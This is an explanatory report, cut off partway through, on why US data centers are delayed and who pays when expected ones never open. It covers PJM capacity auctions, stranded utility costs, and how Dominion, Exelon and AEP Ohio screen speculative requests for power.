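Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10% of a data center's cost, but one missing part can hold up the whole site. Before 2020, a high-power transformer took 24 to 30 months to arrive. Tom's Hardware, citing Sightline's data, put the longest waits in 2026 at five years. Imports of high-power transformers from China grew from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025.

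Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that equipment is scarce but think the largest companies can get around the shortage. Hyperscalers order transformers well before construction, pay in advance to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, and sometimes buy from Chinese suppliers. If Knuhtsen and colleagues are right, the shortage mainly affects developers with less money. Some of those developers may also have announced opening dates before they ordered any equipment.

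Ordinary construction problems also cause delays. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported that shortages of skilled labor were threatening even high-profile projects backed by large technology companies. In Denton, Texas, the data center company Core Scientific missed its target of 250 MW by the end of 2025 after permitting problems, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's new chips.

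**Permits.** Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are planning a campus in New Mexico that has money and a customer but has had repeated permit problems. The developers planned to power it with its own two gas-fired plants, each sized to stay just below the emissions limit that triggers stricter rules. The state's environment department objected that both plants could easily exceed that limit. The department received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit less.

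The fuel cells also need gas, and the pipeline that would supply it had no approved route. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC, which also regulates interstate gas pipelines, opened a full review. SemiAnalysis changed its estimate for the site's first power to 2029. Oracle had told investors in June to expect the first half of 2027. In September Oracle warned people involved in the project that power might be late, according to a summary of the Financial Times article, but it kept its opening date.

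**Local opposition.** Residents object to data centers over electricity bills, water, land and noise. According to Denning, the research initiative Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth an estimated $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reported that another firm, Relae, counted 16 projects worth $64 billion for the third quarter.

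Data Center Watch includes delayed projects, while Relae counts only projects that stopped, so the drop from 75 projects to 45 to 16 does not establish a steep fall in opposition. By Relae's count, opposition ended more than twice as many projects as in the same quarter of 2025, when it ended seven. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ended four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted roughly $77 billion of US investment, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026).

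Wang told Latitude Media that community resistance had become "a true material driver of attrition". Knuhtsen and colleagues think it has little effect on what opens in 2026, because most of the proposals it stops have no equipment on order and no interconnection agreement. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban on large data centers in April, but the state had less than 5 MW planned. Both views can be true, because opponents can block many proposals without stopping much that is already under construction. Developers also often move a withdrawn proposal to a friendlier county, so a canceled site may reduce the number of duplicate requests without reducing the number of data centers.

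The effect could grow. After the November 2026 midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, as Wilden reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026). The estimate measures exposure to political change, so none of that capacity is necessarily delayed.

Financing became a more prominent explanation in the autumn. Christian reported that developers were borrowing at high interest rates in a shaky bond market, and that shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI computing power, had fallen by more than 27% in a month. The Financial Times found that AI companies in a hurry for computing capacity had relied on inexperienced suppliers without fully checking whether those suppliers could finance and build what they promised.

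Financial trouble can turn a delay into a cancellation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British company that plans to build a data center in West Virginia. If Nscale cannot raise the money or delivers the data center late, Anthropic may be able to end the contract, and the site would lose its customer.

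## Who pays when an expected data center does not arrive?

A data center that never opens can raise other people's electricity bills. If the utility has built lines, a substation or a power plant for it, the remaining customers usually cover the cost. Even if the utility has built nothing, the request may have raised a load forecast, which can make customers across a region pay more for future power.

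### When the utility has already built

State regulators set a utility's prices so that it recovers the cost of approved equipment over several decades, plus a return for its investors. A large customer that arrives on schedule pays its share through its bills. If it doesn't arrive, its share becomes a stranded cost, meaning one that the intended customer isn't paying. The utility can then ask regulators to spread that cost over its other customers.

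Take a utility that spends $100 million on a substation for a 300 MW data center. Developers often pay for a substation that serves only their own site, so assume that the utility paid for this one and planned to recover the money through the data center's bills. The other assumptions, all illustrative, are:

- The utility earns 7.5% a year on the money it has not yet recovered, which is $7.5 million in the first year.
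- It recovers the $100 million evenly over 40 years, or $2.5 million a year.
- Taxes and maintenance cost $2 million a year.
- The data center would pay the whole $12 million if it used 300 MW, and proportionally less if it used less.
- The utility's 500,000 other customers split the rest equally.

| What happens | Data center pays, first year | Others pay, first year | Cost per other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
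| It uses all 300 MW | $12 million | $0 | $0 |
| It uses 100 MW | $4 million | $8 million | $16 |
| It never comes | $0 | $12 million | $24 |

The yearly cost falls to about $10 million after ten years as the utility recovers its money. If no one ever used the substation, the other customers would pay about $334 million for it over 40 years. A single unused substation adds little to each bill, but a utility with ten would charge each customer $240 for them in the first year.

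The loss could be much smaller if another customer takes over the connection. That is likely in a busy market such as northern Virginia and less likely at a remote site. A power plant costs far more than a substation, but the utility can sell the plant's electricity to other customers.

The state commission can also refuse to let the utility charge customers for the cost. If it decides in a prudency review that building the substation was unreasonable, the utility's shareholders lose the money. It may be hard to show that the decision to build was unreasonable if the developer looked credible and had signed an agreement. Some contracts avoid the problem by making the developer pay for power it reserved but didn't use.

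Utilities profit from what they build, so they have a reason to risk overbuilding. Customers bear that risk because they cannot switch to another network, as the Maryland Office of People's Counsel argued in *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter to PJM's board. The office is a state agency that represents household customers.

### How PJM buys future capacity

PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, pays power plants for promising to be available when the region needs them, separately from the electricity they generate. That promise is called capacity. PJM normally auctions capacity about three years before the year it covers, which runs from June through May, but recent auctions have been held closer to the start of that year.

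PJM starts with its forecast of peak demand and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, currently 20%. It uses the total to draw a demand curve, which lets the price rise as capacity gets scarcer. Power plant owners then submit offers, as do customers willing to cut their use on request. The price is set where the offers meet the curve, and PJM pays it to every seller whose offer it accepts, including those who would have taken much less. The companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and generally pass the cost on.

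Because every seller gets the same price, a small error in the forecast can be expensive. Suppose PJM needs 130,000 MW and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, which comes to $4.7 billion a year. Ten 300 MW data centers then add 3,000 MW to the forecast, and PJM has to accept more expensive offers, which raises the price to $150 and the yearly cost to $7.3 billion. Only $164 million of the $2.5 billion increase pays for the extra 3,000 MW. The other $2.4 billion comes from paying the higher price for capacity the region needed anyway.

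If those ten data centers never open, the power plants' owners still collect the money for keeping the plants available. The customers who pay it could live several states away from the proposed sites.

### How a request gets into the forecast

PJM forecasts most demand with a statistical model that uses weather, economic and appliance data. The model can't predict that a developer will build a 300 MW campus in a particular county, so PJM asks utilities to report large additions separately. It calls these large load adjustments.

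PJM sends its request to utilities in July, and they reply by early September, according to *Incorporating Data Center Loads in PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026). The utilities present their figures to a PJM committee that month. PJM staff evaluate the figures in the autumn and publish the forecast in January. To avoid counting existing data centers twice, PJM subtracts their past electricity use from the historical data it feeds into the model, then adds the demand from all data centers, existing and planned, to the model's output.

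The lists that utilities submit are the weak point, because duplicate requests can put the same 300 MW project on two utilities' lists and add 600 MW to the region's forecast.

### How much data centers have added to the auctions

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much less each auction would have cost without data centers. Its estimates total $23.1 billion for the three auctions that cover June 2025 to May 2028, according to its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). After the next auction, in July 2026, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for another $6.3 billion.

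The table combines the monitor's estimates with prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figure for 2025/26 is the $23.1 billion minus the figures for the other two years.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW per day | Total | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no figure | no figure |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
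| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

Data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions. They explain only part of the increase. Even by the monitor's count, the 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion without them, more than twice the previous year's total. PJM had changed several rules that year, including how much credit each plant gets toward the target. PJM also notes that the totals overstate what customers pay, because some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

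Customers have already paid part of the increase. Capacity cost $9.48 more per megawatt-hour in 2025 than in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $95 more if all customers shared the cost evenly. Levy reported in *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don't exist yet* (2025) that PECO, Philadelphia's utility, attributed a bill increase in 2025 to wholesale prices that data center demand had pushed up.

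Most of the money is for data centers that did not exist at the time of the forecast. Utility Dive reported in January 2026 that the monitor attributed $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion over three auctions to forecast data centers. That leaves about $1.8 billion for existing ones. In the December 2025 auction, for 2027/28, forecast data centers accounted for $6.2 billion and existing ones for about $0.3 billion.

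The split may understate how much existing data centers raise the price. When supply is tight, the last few thousand megawatts of demand tend to raise the price the most, so the result can depend on which data centers an analyst removes from the calculation first.

The $21.3 billion covers all the forecast growth in data center demand, including projects that will open on schedule, so it is not the cost of speculative requests alone. Other customers may also object to paying more because of the projects that do open, but that capacity will be used. No one can yet tell how much of the money was for data centers that will never open.

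### What a smaller forecast would have saved

A price cap makes the cost of speculative requests even harder to estimate. After the price jumped in 2025/26, PJM agreed on a cap with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The monitor estimated that without the cap, the 2027/28 auction would have cost $26.3 billion instead of $16.4 billion. PJM has since extended the cap, and the July 2026 auction also reached it.

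Once the price is at the cap, more demand cannot raise it, and a small cut in demand may not lower it. In January 2026, weeks after the 2027/28 auction, PJM lowered its forecast for summer 2027 by about 4 GW. Stricter vetting of large loads was one reason, along with weaker economic and electric vehicle projections. According to Utility Dive, the lower forecast reduced the region's shortfall from 6.5 GW to about 2.6 GW. If PJM had used the new forecast in the auction, the region would still have been short of its target, so the price might well have stayed at the cap.

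PJM's chief executive, David Mills, used the same reasoning when Maryland's People's Counsel asked for late corrections to the forecast for the 2029/30 auction. Demand would have to fall a lot before the price dropped below the cap, he replied, so a correction would not affect customers' bills (Mills, 2026). A few gigawatts of speculative requests may therefore have cost customers little in the capped auctions, even though the full data center forecast cost them billions. The 2025/26 auction had no such cap, so a forecast error could have cost them more.

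### Maryland's complaint about the utilities' lists

By autumn 2025 the utilities' lists were growing quickly. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel added up the new submissions and found 32 GW of additional demand by 2028, 68% more than in PJM's previous forecast, and 60 GW by 2030, 83% more. The 2030 figure exceeded the peak demand of California's main grid.

The office doubted that anyone could build that much. It cited a federal estimate that data center demand would grow by 50 GW nationwide by 2030, and a separate estimate that a 1 GW data center costs about $30 billion. At that price, the 32 GW due in one region by 2028 would cost about $960 billion. OpenAI and the four largest cloud and social media companies were on track to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025.

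The office's main finding was that utilities used very different standards to decide which projects to include and often disclosed too little for outsiders to judge them.

- **Dominion** had a clear series of contracts, from engineering letters to full service agreements. However, its forecast appeared to follow the rate at which it had connected data centers in the past, and after 2035 it exceeded the demand under service agreements.
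- **AEP** had its stricter Ohio tariff, but the office could not tell how much of the cost of expanding the grid its customers had agreed to cover.
- **ComEd**, the utility for northern Illinois, was still seeking approval for its data center terms. It had not disclosed whether they would match AEP's or Dominion's, or whether they would reduce its forecast.
- **PPL**, in Pennsylvania, said it had contracts for its projects but described the customers' commitments only in general terms.

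PJM had asked utilities about contracts in its guidance but had not required a uniform standard. The office argued that a signed contract alone was weak evidence, because it can impose few obligations and be easy to leave. It wanted PJM to sort projects by how well utilities could verify them and to use mainly the most certain group in capacity auctions. The office advocates for customers, so it had reason to prefer a low forecast, but the differences it described appear in the utilities' own filings.

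### What PJM changed

PJM adopted something close to that proposal for its January 2026 forecast. In *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, Mooney (2025) describes how PJM sorted projects into "firm" and "non-firm". Projects with an electric service agreement or a construction commitment generally counted as firm, and only those could affect the capacity auction. For most utilities, PJM left non-firm projects out of the forecast for years before 2030 and cut their projected load by at least half after that.

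PJM also stopped assuming that a data center would use all the power it requested. Unless a utility had evidence for a higher figure, PJM counted 70% of the request and spread the growth over at least three years. The table applies those rules to a 300 MW data center that opens in mid-2028 and grows at an even pace.

| Summer | Request at face value | Firm | Non-firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 300 MW | 70 MW | 0 MW |
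| 2030 | 300 MW | 140 MW | 70 MW or less |
| 2031 | 300 MW | 210 MW | 105 MW or less |

PJM cut non-firm projects further because the total was implausible. After reviewing national projections, it concluded that data centers in its region could grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030, half of what the utilities had submitted.

The new rules lowered the near-term forecast. In its January report, PJM (2026) cut its forecast of peak demand for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, from the previous year's forecast. PJM used the lower forecast in the July 2026 auction, where the price still reached the cap. But it raised its forecast for the mid-2030s, so it evidently did not dismiss most of the expected growth.

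The standards still vary by utility. PJM accepted a construction commitment and a deposit as proof in ComEd's territory, while for some other utilities it accepted any contract or a project already under construction. A project might therefore count as firm in one territory and non-firm in another.

PJM has asked for more detail for its 2027 forecast. The new form covers the owner, location, land rights, permits, project stage and financial obligations (Mooney 2026, *Inputs and Modeling*). State officials can review the submissions informally. PJM has hired a consultancy, Charles River Associates, to check them (Bobbio 2026, *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments*). The consultancy's review was on the agenda for a committee meeting on 24 November 2026 (PJM, *Load Analysis Subcommittee* page).

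Duplicate requests remain a problem. In a December 2025 letter to Maryland, Mills (2025) wrote that PJM had proposed requiring utilities to ask customers about their other requests inside and outside the region. The following June, a participant in PJM's *LAS Stakeholder Feedback Poll* (2026) asked how PJM avoids counting the same project twice.

### The monitor's doubts and PPL's reply

Bowring told Levy in November 2025, shortly before PJM presented its new method, that "nobody really knows" about the forecasts. He said no one had looked closely enough to separate real projects from speculative and double-counted ones.

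PPL, which delivers power to 1.5 million customers, expected data centers to more than triple its peak demand by 2030. Vincent Sorgi, the chief executive of its parent company, told analysts that the projects "are real, they are coming fast and furious" and that there was no near-term risk of building too many power plants. PPL said that contracts backed the projects in its forecast, with financial commitments that often reached tens of millions of dollars.

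Tens of millions of dollars would deter a developer that is only testing the market, but it is small next to the cost of a data center. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 300 MW campus costs $9 billion, so a $30 million commitment is about 0.3% of that. A developer that lost its tenant or its financing could still find it cheaper to walk away than to build. PPL's contracts also varied in strength. PJM counted PPL's projects with service agreements as firm and those with only a preliminary letter as non-firm.

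Sorgi's point about power plants is more convincing. In the July 2026 auction, the region bought more than 138,000 MW, of which only about 525 MW came from new plants and upgrades to old ones. At that pace, overbuilding is hardly an immediate danger. But customers can still overpay, since most of the extra money goes to existing plants.

Actual demand partly supports the utilities. In May 2026, PJM (2026) published its first comparison of forecast and actual data center load. In the four utility zones with published data, PJM had forecast 7,566 MW for July 2025, and data centers used 8,167 MW, 8% more than forecast. In Dominion's zone, they used 12% more than forecast.

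That result covers a forecast made only months ahead, when most of the data centers were presumably already running. It doesn't test the forecasts for 2028 or 2030, when speculative projects matter most. PPL's zone had no past data to compare. Sussler (2026) asked on Maryland's behalf, in *Questions for PJM Subject Matter Experts*, whether PJM could match the measured demand to individual projects in the forecast. Maryland also wanted PJM to track delays and cancellations. Without that information, unexpectedly high demand from one data center could hide the fact that another never opened.

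### What happens if the demand is real

If PJM discounts too many real projects, it will buy too little capacity, and the region may not have enough power when the data centers open. For example, PJM would count ten firm projects of 300 MW each as 2,100 MW once they had finished growing. If they used 90% of their requests instead of 70%, they would need 2,700 MW, and the forecast would be 600 MW too low. PJM allows for this to some extent, and it accepted a higher rate for AEP because the utility had data to support it.

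The PJM region has little room for such an error. Its July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's target, and the previous auction fell short by about 6,517 MW. Even with plants committed outside the auction, the latest reserve was 14.7% instead of the targeted 20%. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it would have to run the grid with smaller reserves and more risk. It attributes the earlier shortfall to a surge in data center demand and supply-chain problems.

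A low forecast can make the shortage worse if it reduces the capacity price, because fewer companies then have reason to build plants or keep old ones open. An unreliable forecast can also discourage investment, even when it is high. A plant has to earn money for decades, and an investor who expects half the demand to disappear may not build one. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that uncertainty about data center growth was one reason investors were reluctant to build.

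The monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), proposes removing uncertain demand from the main auction, which would include only ordinary demand and data centers already operating on 1 June 2026. New data centers would pay for new power plants through 15-year contracts. If a data center failed to open, it and the plant's owner would bear the loss. The monitor has also suggested that data centers without their own new supply could connect if they agreed to cut their power use before other customers during a shortage.

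PJM has asked FERC to approve a related change, starting with the auction for 2029/30. Mills wrote that the change would leave new large loads out of the demand curve unless they brought their own new capacity. Speculative projects would then no longer raise the auction price. But PJM would also not have bought capacity in that auction for real projects without their own supply, which would still need power when they opened.

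## What must a developer show before a utility reserves power for it?

How PJM sorts projects into firm and non-firm depends on what each utility asks developers to prove. There is no national list of requirements, so a developer may need little more than a site plan in one territory and millions of dollars in another. The requirements below are listed roughly in the order a developer can meet them. A utility may impose only some of them, and it may study a project long before reserving power for it.

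### Land and a study fee

A developer usually must first show site control, a documented right to use the land. Knuhtsen and colleagues count a completed purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long-term ground lease or an exclusivity agreement as site control. They also count land the developer controls through an affiliate or shell company. Dominion asks for an engineered site plan as well.

Requiring site control rules out developers that have only identified a promising location. It does little to stop land speculators, who may have nothing except land. An option to buy is also much cheaper than the land, and a developer that changes its mind can let the option expire. Large companies can pass this test at several sites at once. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe holding land in multiple locations as the normal first step for hyperscalers and other leading operators.

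The study fee pays for the utility's engineering work and discourages casual requests. Dominion collects $250,000, according to Blackwell (2026), a letter to PJM from the director of the utility's data center practice. If this fee were the only cost of seeking the $50 million connection in the earlier example, a developer could justify filing a request at any site with more than a 0.5% chance of success.

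### Other requests for the same project

A utility can ask a developer to sign a statement listing any similar requests the developer has made elsewhere. Texas law requires such a statement for requests at other sites in the state, and PJM has proposed that its utilities ask for one too.

Disclosing duplicate requests can improve load forecasts. If a developer discloses that it has requested 300 MW from each of five utilities for one campus, each utility could count 60 MW, and the five forecasts would add up to the 300 MW the developer wants. But whichever utility the developer chooses would have to supply all 300 MW, so each would still have to decide whether to prepare for the whole campus.

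Utilities have a hard time catching developers who hide their requests at other sites, because developers file under different company names and utilities keep their lists confidential. Disclosing those requests doesn't disqualify a developer, since comparing several sites is a sensible way to choose one. In Argus Media's *US utilities boost capex plans to records on AI demand* (2026), Hoos of Aurora Energy Research said that very few forecasts took into account how likely large customers were to be shopping around.

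### Permits

A developer must show zoning and construction approvals and, if the site will generate its own electricity, an air permit. This requirement rules out projects that local officials have refused or whose developers never applied for approval.

A land speculator may get permits because a site with zoning approval is worth more to a buyer, and a serious developer may not have them yet, as with Oracle's New Mexico campus. Since developers often move a withdrawn proposal elsewhere, a missing permit is better evidence about the site than about whether the company will build a data center somewhere.

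Long waits also make it hard to require every permit before a developer joins the queue. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. The developer would be designing a building that might not have power for most of a decade, and some of its permits could expire before then.

### Money and a customer

A utility can judge whether a developer is able to pay by looking at the developer's credit rating, audited accounts, letters from lenders or a guarantee from a parent company. The guarantee matters because the company that signs the application may exist only for that project and own very little.

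GlobeSt, a real estate news site citing the Financial Times, reported that AEP Ohio cut its pending data center pipeline by nearly 30% in October 2025 by removing developers it considered too weak financially. This cut may be only part of the larger drop BloombergNEF reported after AEP Ohio adopted its tariff.

A financial test is good at screening out small developers that hope to find investors later, though it can also exclude a new company that would have found them. It is much less effective against duplicate requests, because a hyperscaler that asks for power at five sites can afford to build at any of them and so passes the test at all five.

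The best evidence of a customer is a signed lease with a company that will use the computers. Requiring one would have ruled out the 400 MW Texas campus that APR Energy announced while it was still looking for a tenant. A letter of intent is weaker because it is often non-binding, and a technology company could give similar letters to several developers. If five developers each filed one truthful request based on those letters, utilities would count the same company's demand five times.

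Requiring a lease would also shut out developers whose prospective tenants want to know, before they sign, when power will arrive. Blackwell's description of Dominion's process does not mention a tenant at any stage.

### Equipment orders and construction

A purchase order for transformers or switchgear shows that a developer has spent money, especially if it comes with a receipt for the deposit. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that several large manufacturers have sold their main lines three to four years ahead, and have heard that prepayments of 10–15% are standard for on-site power systems.

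However, an equipment order doesn't tie the developer to a particular site. A company that buys equipment in bulk can send a transformer to whichever of its campuses gets power first. If a developer abandons an order, the manufacturer can give the production slot to the next buyer, so the developer might lose only part of what it paid or negotiate a refund.

Construction is the hardest evidence to fake, but a groundbreaking is a poor measure of construction progress. Cloudburst broke ground in San Marcos, Texas, in November 2025. Seven months later, Knuhtsen and colleagues found from recent images that Cloudburst had not started the building's shell. Even a building with a finished shell may be less complete than it appears. In September 2025, an executive at the Nebius campus in New Jersey said that a 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Satellite images from that month showed workers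 installing cooling equipment for only half of the building.

Few developers will build a data center before they know it will have power, so a utility can't reasonably require construction before it reserves capacity. It can instead set deadlines and give the capacity to someone else if the developer misses them.

### How Dominion sorts its projects

Dominion, which serves the world's largest data center market, requires several of these proofs across three successive contracts. The table shows what each contract requires, according to Blackwell's letter, and how much capacity was under each in July 2025.

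| Contract | What the developer provides | What Dominion does | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | Site control, a site plan and $250,000 | Studies the connection | 30.1 GW |
| Construction letter | A promise to repay Dominion's spending if it cancels, and equipment deposits | Reserves capacity and builds the connection | 7.1 GW |
| Electric service agreement | Collateral and a commitment to a specific capacity | Installs a meter and supplies power | 9.8 GW |

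The engineering study takes nine to 12 months. From it, the developer learns what equipment the site needs, how much it will cost and when power could arrive. The developer can then withdraw. To continue, it must request a construction letter within 90 days and sign it within another 90, or Dominion cancels the project. For $250,000, plus whatever it paid for the land and the site plan, a speculator could therefore spend up to about 18 months looking for a buyer. It would have no reserved capacity during that time, but it could show the study to potential buyers.

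Dominion reserves power only when the developer signs the construction letter, and it treats the project as firm from then on. The developer must pay a deposit before Dominion orders equipment with a long delivery time. Dominion returns the deposit when the site is switched on, typically three years later. The developer must also sign an electric service agreement before the site is switched on. If it refuses, Dominion cancels the project and charges the developer for everything the utility has invested.

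A developer with a construction letter can still fail, but the cost of withdrawing rises as Dominion builds. With an engineering letter, that cost barely rises after the first day.

DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion sees $137M net income boost from rate increase*, reported that the total had grown to 54.9 GW by 30 October 2026, with more than 12 GW under electric service agreements. That leaves up to 43 GW under the two kinds of letter. If the split between them were the same as in July 2025, about 35 GW would be at the engineering stage, but the split may have changed. Latitude Media reported about 9 GW under construction letters in November 2025, more than the 7.1 GW in Blackwell's letter, even though the overall totals were almost identical. Some projects had probably moved from engineering to construction in between.

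Projects are advancing, but new ones are arriving about as quickly, so the share of capacity under service agreements has stayed at about 22%. In December 2024, according to Utility Dive, these agreements covered 8.8 GW of a total of about 40 GW. They have since grown to cover 12 GW of 54.9 GW.

Dominion's chief financial officer, Steven Ridge, said in February 2026 that service agreements and construction letters more than covered the utility's forecast of data center demand through 2045, Argus Media reported. But according to the figures in Blackwell's letter, those contracts totaled 16.9 GW of capacity, only slightly more than the 16.6 GW of demand Dominion forecast by 2046. To reach the forecast from those contracts alone, data centers would have to use 98% of the capacity they had reserved.

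Dominion's data centers drew 4 GW at the 2025 peak, only about 41% of the 9.8 GW then under service agreements, partly because many were presumably still filling up. If they eventually used 70%, as PJM usually assumes, the 16.9 GW would produce 11.8 GW of demand. Dominion would need roughly another 7 GW of contracts to meet its forecast. Those could come from projects with engineering letters, but Dominion doesn't consider those projects firm.

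### What Exelon cut

Exelon, which owns ComEd in northern Illinois, PECO in Philadelphia and other utilities in the Mid-Atlantic, sorts requests by how likely they are to go ahead. In September 2025, Exelon (2025) told PJM that it had 65 GW of large-load requests and considered 20 GW highly probable, including 16 GW at ComEd. It excluded the other 45 GW from its forecast. Exelon also assumed customers would use 70% of what they requested and take five to eight years to reach that level, which reduced the 20 GW to 14 GW of demand in 2040.

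By November, Exelon put its highly probable total at 18 GW. Utility Dive's *Exelon seeks power supply role* described this as load in official engineering phases with paid deposits. On a call with analysts that month, Exelon's chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, described a stricter standard. She said that before counting a project, Exelon wanted to finish a cluster study, which examines a group of requests together, and have the customer sign a transmission agreement (S&P Global, 2025).

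These contracts, called transmission security agreements, include credit requirements, a revenue commitment, and payments if the customer falls short. ComEd announced its first set in January 2026 and said the agreements would make projects pay their fair share even if the projects did not fully materialize. It had signed eight, covering more than 6.5 GW and over $2 billion in transmission charges over ten years, according to *ComEd Signs Eight TSAs to Secure Over 6.5GW Load*, a summary on an investment website. That averages about $92 million for a 300 MW data center, which is a much greater commitment than a study fee.

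The agreements concern transmission, which FERC regulates, and BTW Media describes them as FERC-approved. FERC's approval covers the contract terms and doesn't certify that the customer will build.

Exelon's high-probability load fell to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026, from the 18 GW it reported at the end of 2025. "We now weed out speculative projects," Jones told analysts, according to Utility Dive. ComEd accounted for about 9 GW of the remaining load and the Mid-Atlantic utilities for about 2 GW.

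The new total still includes many projects that have not met the standard Jones described in November. BTW Media reported that about 40% of the 11 GW had signed agreements, backed by roughly $1 billion in collateral. The rest, about 6.6 GW, qualified because it was in advanced design. Exelon says the agreements have secured more than $1 billion in "customer protections", a broader term that may cover more than collateral.

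The figures for signed agreements are also hard to reconcile. Forty percent of 11 GW is 4.4 GW, yet ComEd alone had reportedly signed agreements for more than 6.5 GW by early 2026. Some customers may have withdrawn or reduced their requests, or Exelon may have measured the load differently.

It is unclear how much of the missing 7 GW has been canceled. A project that loses its high-probability status could move to Exelon's separate pipeline of about 25 GW in current or future cluster studies. Exelon does not name the customers or sites, so outsiders can't trace projects between the two lists. The cut is good evidence that Exelon had been counting projects too generously, but weaker evidence that developers canceled 7 GW of data centers.

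### Removals at Pacific Gas and Electric

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern and central California, dropped about 25 proposed data centers from its queue in 2025. GlobeSt, which cites the Financial Times, does not give PG&E's reason or the size of the projects.

The number alone doesn't show why PG&E removed the 25 requests, and the reason affects what the removals mean. If the requests failed a financial test, as at AEP Ohio, the removals would suggest that PG&E's screening works. If the developers chose sites in other states, the requests may have been duplicates of data centers that someone is now building. PG&E might also have removed real projects that missed a deadline.

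### Two out of three

Knuhtsen and colleagues offer a simpler test, which they use to decide whether a project is past its riskiest stage. It should have at least two, and preferably three, of the following:

- secured land
- a defined source of power, either a grid connection or equipment to generate electricity on site
- approved permits

They add that ordering equipment with long delivery times is also crucial.

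Dominion's contracts fit this rule fairly well, because Dominion starts treating a project as firm at about the same point that SemiAnalysis starts taking it seriously. A developer needs only land for an engineering letter, so at that stage it may have just one of the three things the rule counts. Once it signs a construction letter, it has also reserved power, so it has two.

A utility can't apply the rule in quite the same way, because it is often still deciding whether to supply the project with power. If a developer plans to rely on the grid, the utility can check only its land and permits, and the developer would need both to pass. A developer that has bought its own generators could pass with either land or permits.

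The rule also leaves out money and customers, which AEP Ohio and Exelon care about. Oracle's New Mexico campus had both, but in June 2026 it lacked final permits and a reliable supply of gas for its fuel cells, so it could meet at most one of the three conditions. SemiAnalysis expected the campus to be years late, so the rule was useful for spotting a likely delay, even though the project was hardly speculative.

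The opposite case is a land company that has a site and a grid connection but no tenant, so it meets two of the three conditions. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that businesses such as Lancium and Cloverleaf are doing very well by selling or leasing land that has a grid connection or will soon get one. Some of those sites will become data centers, so a utility that rejected every project without a tenant would turn away real demand. But if the land company can't find a buyer, the utility may have built a connection that nobody uses.

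SemiAnalysis forecasts when data centers will open and can revise a forecast if a project fails. A utility can't easily undo its decision once it has built a substation, so it may reasonably want all three conditions, plus a creditworthy customer and an equipment order, before it spends much of its own money.

Proof of land, permits and transformers wouldn't rule out duplicate requests, because a hyperscaler could secure land and permits at five sites and own enough transformers for any one of them. Utilities would still need the company to commit money at each site, which it would lose at the four it abandoned.

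## How do power contracts make an exaggerated request expensive?

Utilities can make a company commit money at each site through a large-load tariff, a regulator-approved set of prices and contract terms for very large customers only. The customer agrees to pay for most of the power it reserves, even if it doesn't use that power.

AEP Ohio's data center tariff, which took effect in July 2025, is a useful example because the utility has published the terms and what happened to its queue afterward. The current terms are in its tariff book (AEP Ohio, 2026).

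### A bill for unused power

AEP Ohio bills large customers partly on their demand, meaning the most power they draw in any half hour of the month. Under its minimum bill, a 300 MW data center pays demand charges on at least 85% of the power it reserved, even if it draws less.

If a data center reserves 300 MW but never draws more than 100 MW, AEP Ohio bills it as if it had drawn 255 MW. The transmission charges below use the 2026 rate for customers connected to the transmission network, $6.74 per kilowatt per month.

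| Basis of the bill | Billed demand | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use, no minimum | 100 MW | $674,000 | $8.1 million |
| 60% minimum, which still applies to older data centers | 180 MW | $1,213,200 | $14.6 million |
| 85% minimum | 255 MW | $1,718,700 | $20.6 million |
| Use of everything it reserved | 300 MW | $2,022,000 | $24.3 million |

The customer pays about $12.5 million a year more than if it had reserved only the 100 MW it needed. However, the minimum leaves some slack, so a developer that expects to use 255 MW can reserve 300 MW at no extra cost.

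The minimum covers the wires but not the electricity, because AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants. At AEP Ohio's default price for customers at this voltage, about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 MW around the clock for a month would cost about $6.4 million. The minimum therefore adds roughly 15% to the total bill of a data center that uses a third of what it reserved. A company already running a profitable data center might tolerate that. The tariff is much harder on a developer that never builds, because it would owe the charges with no revenue to pay them.

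### What the other terms do

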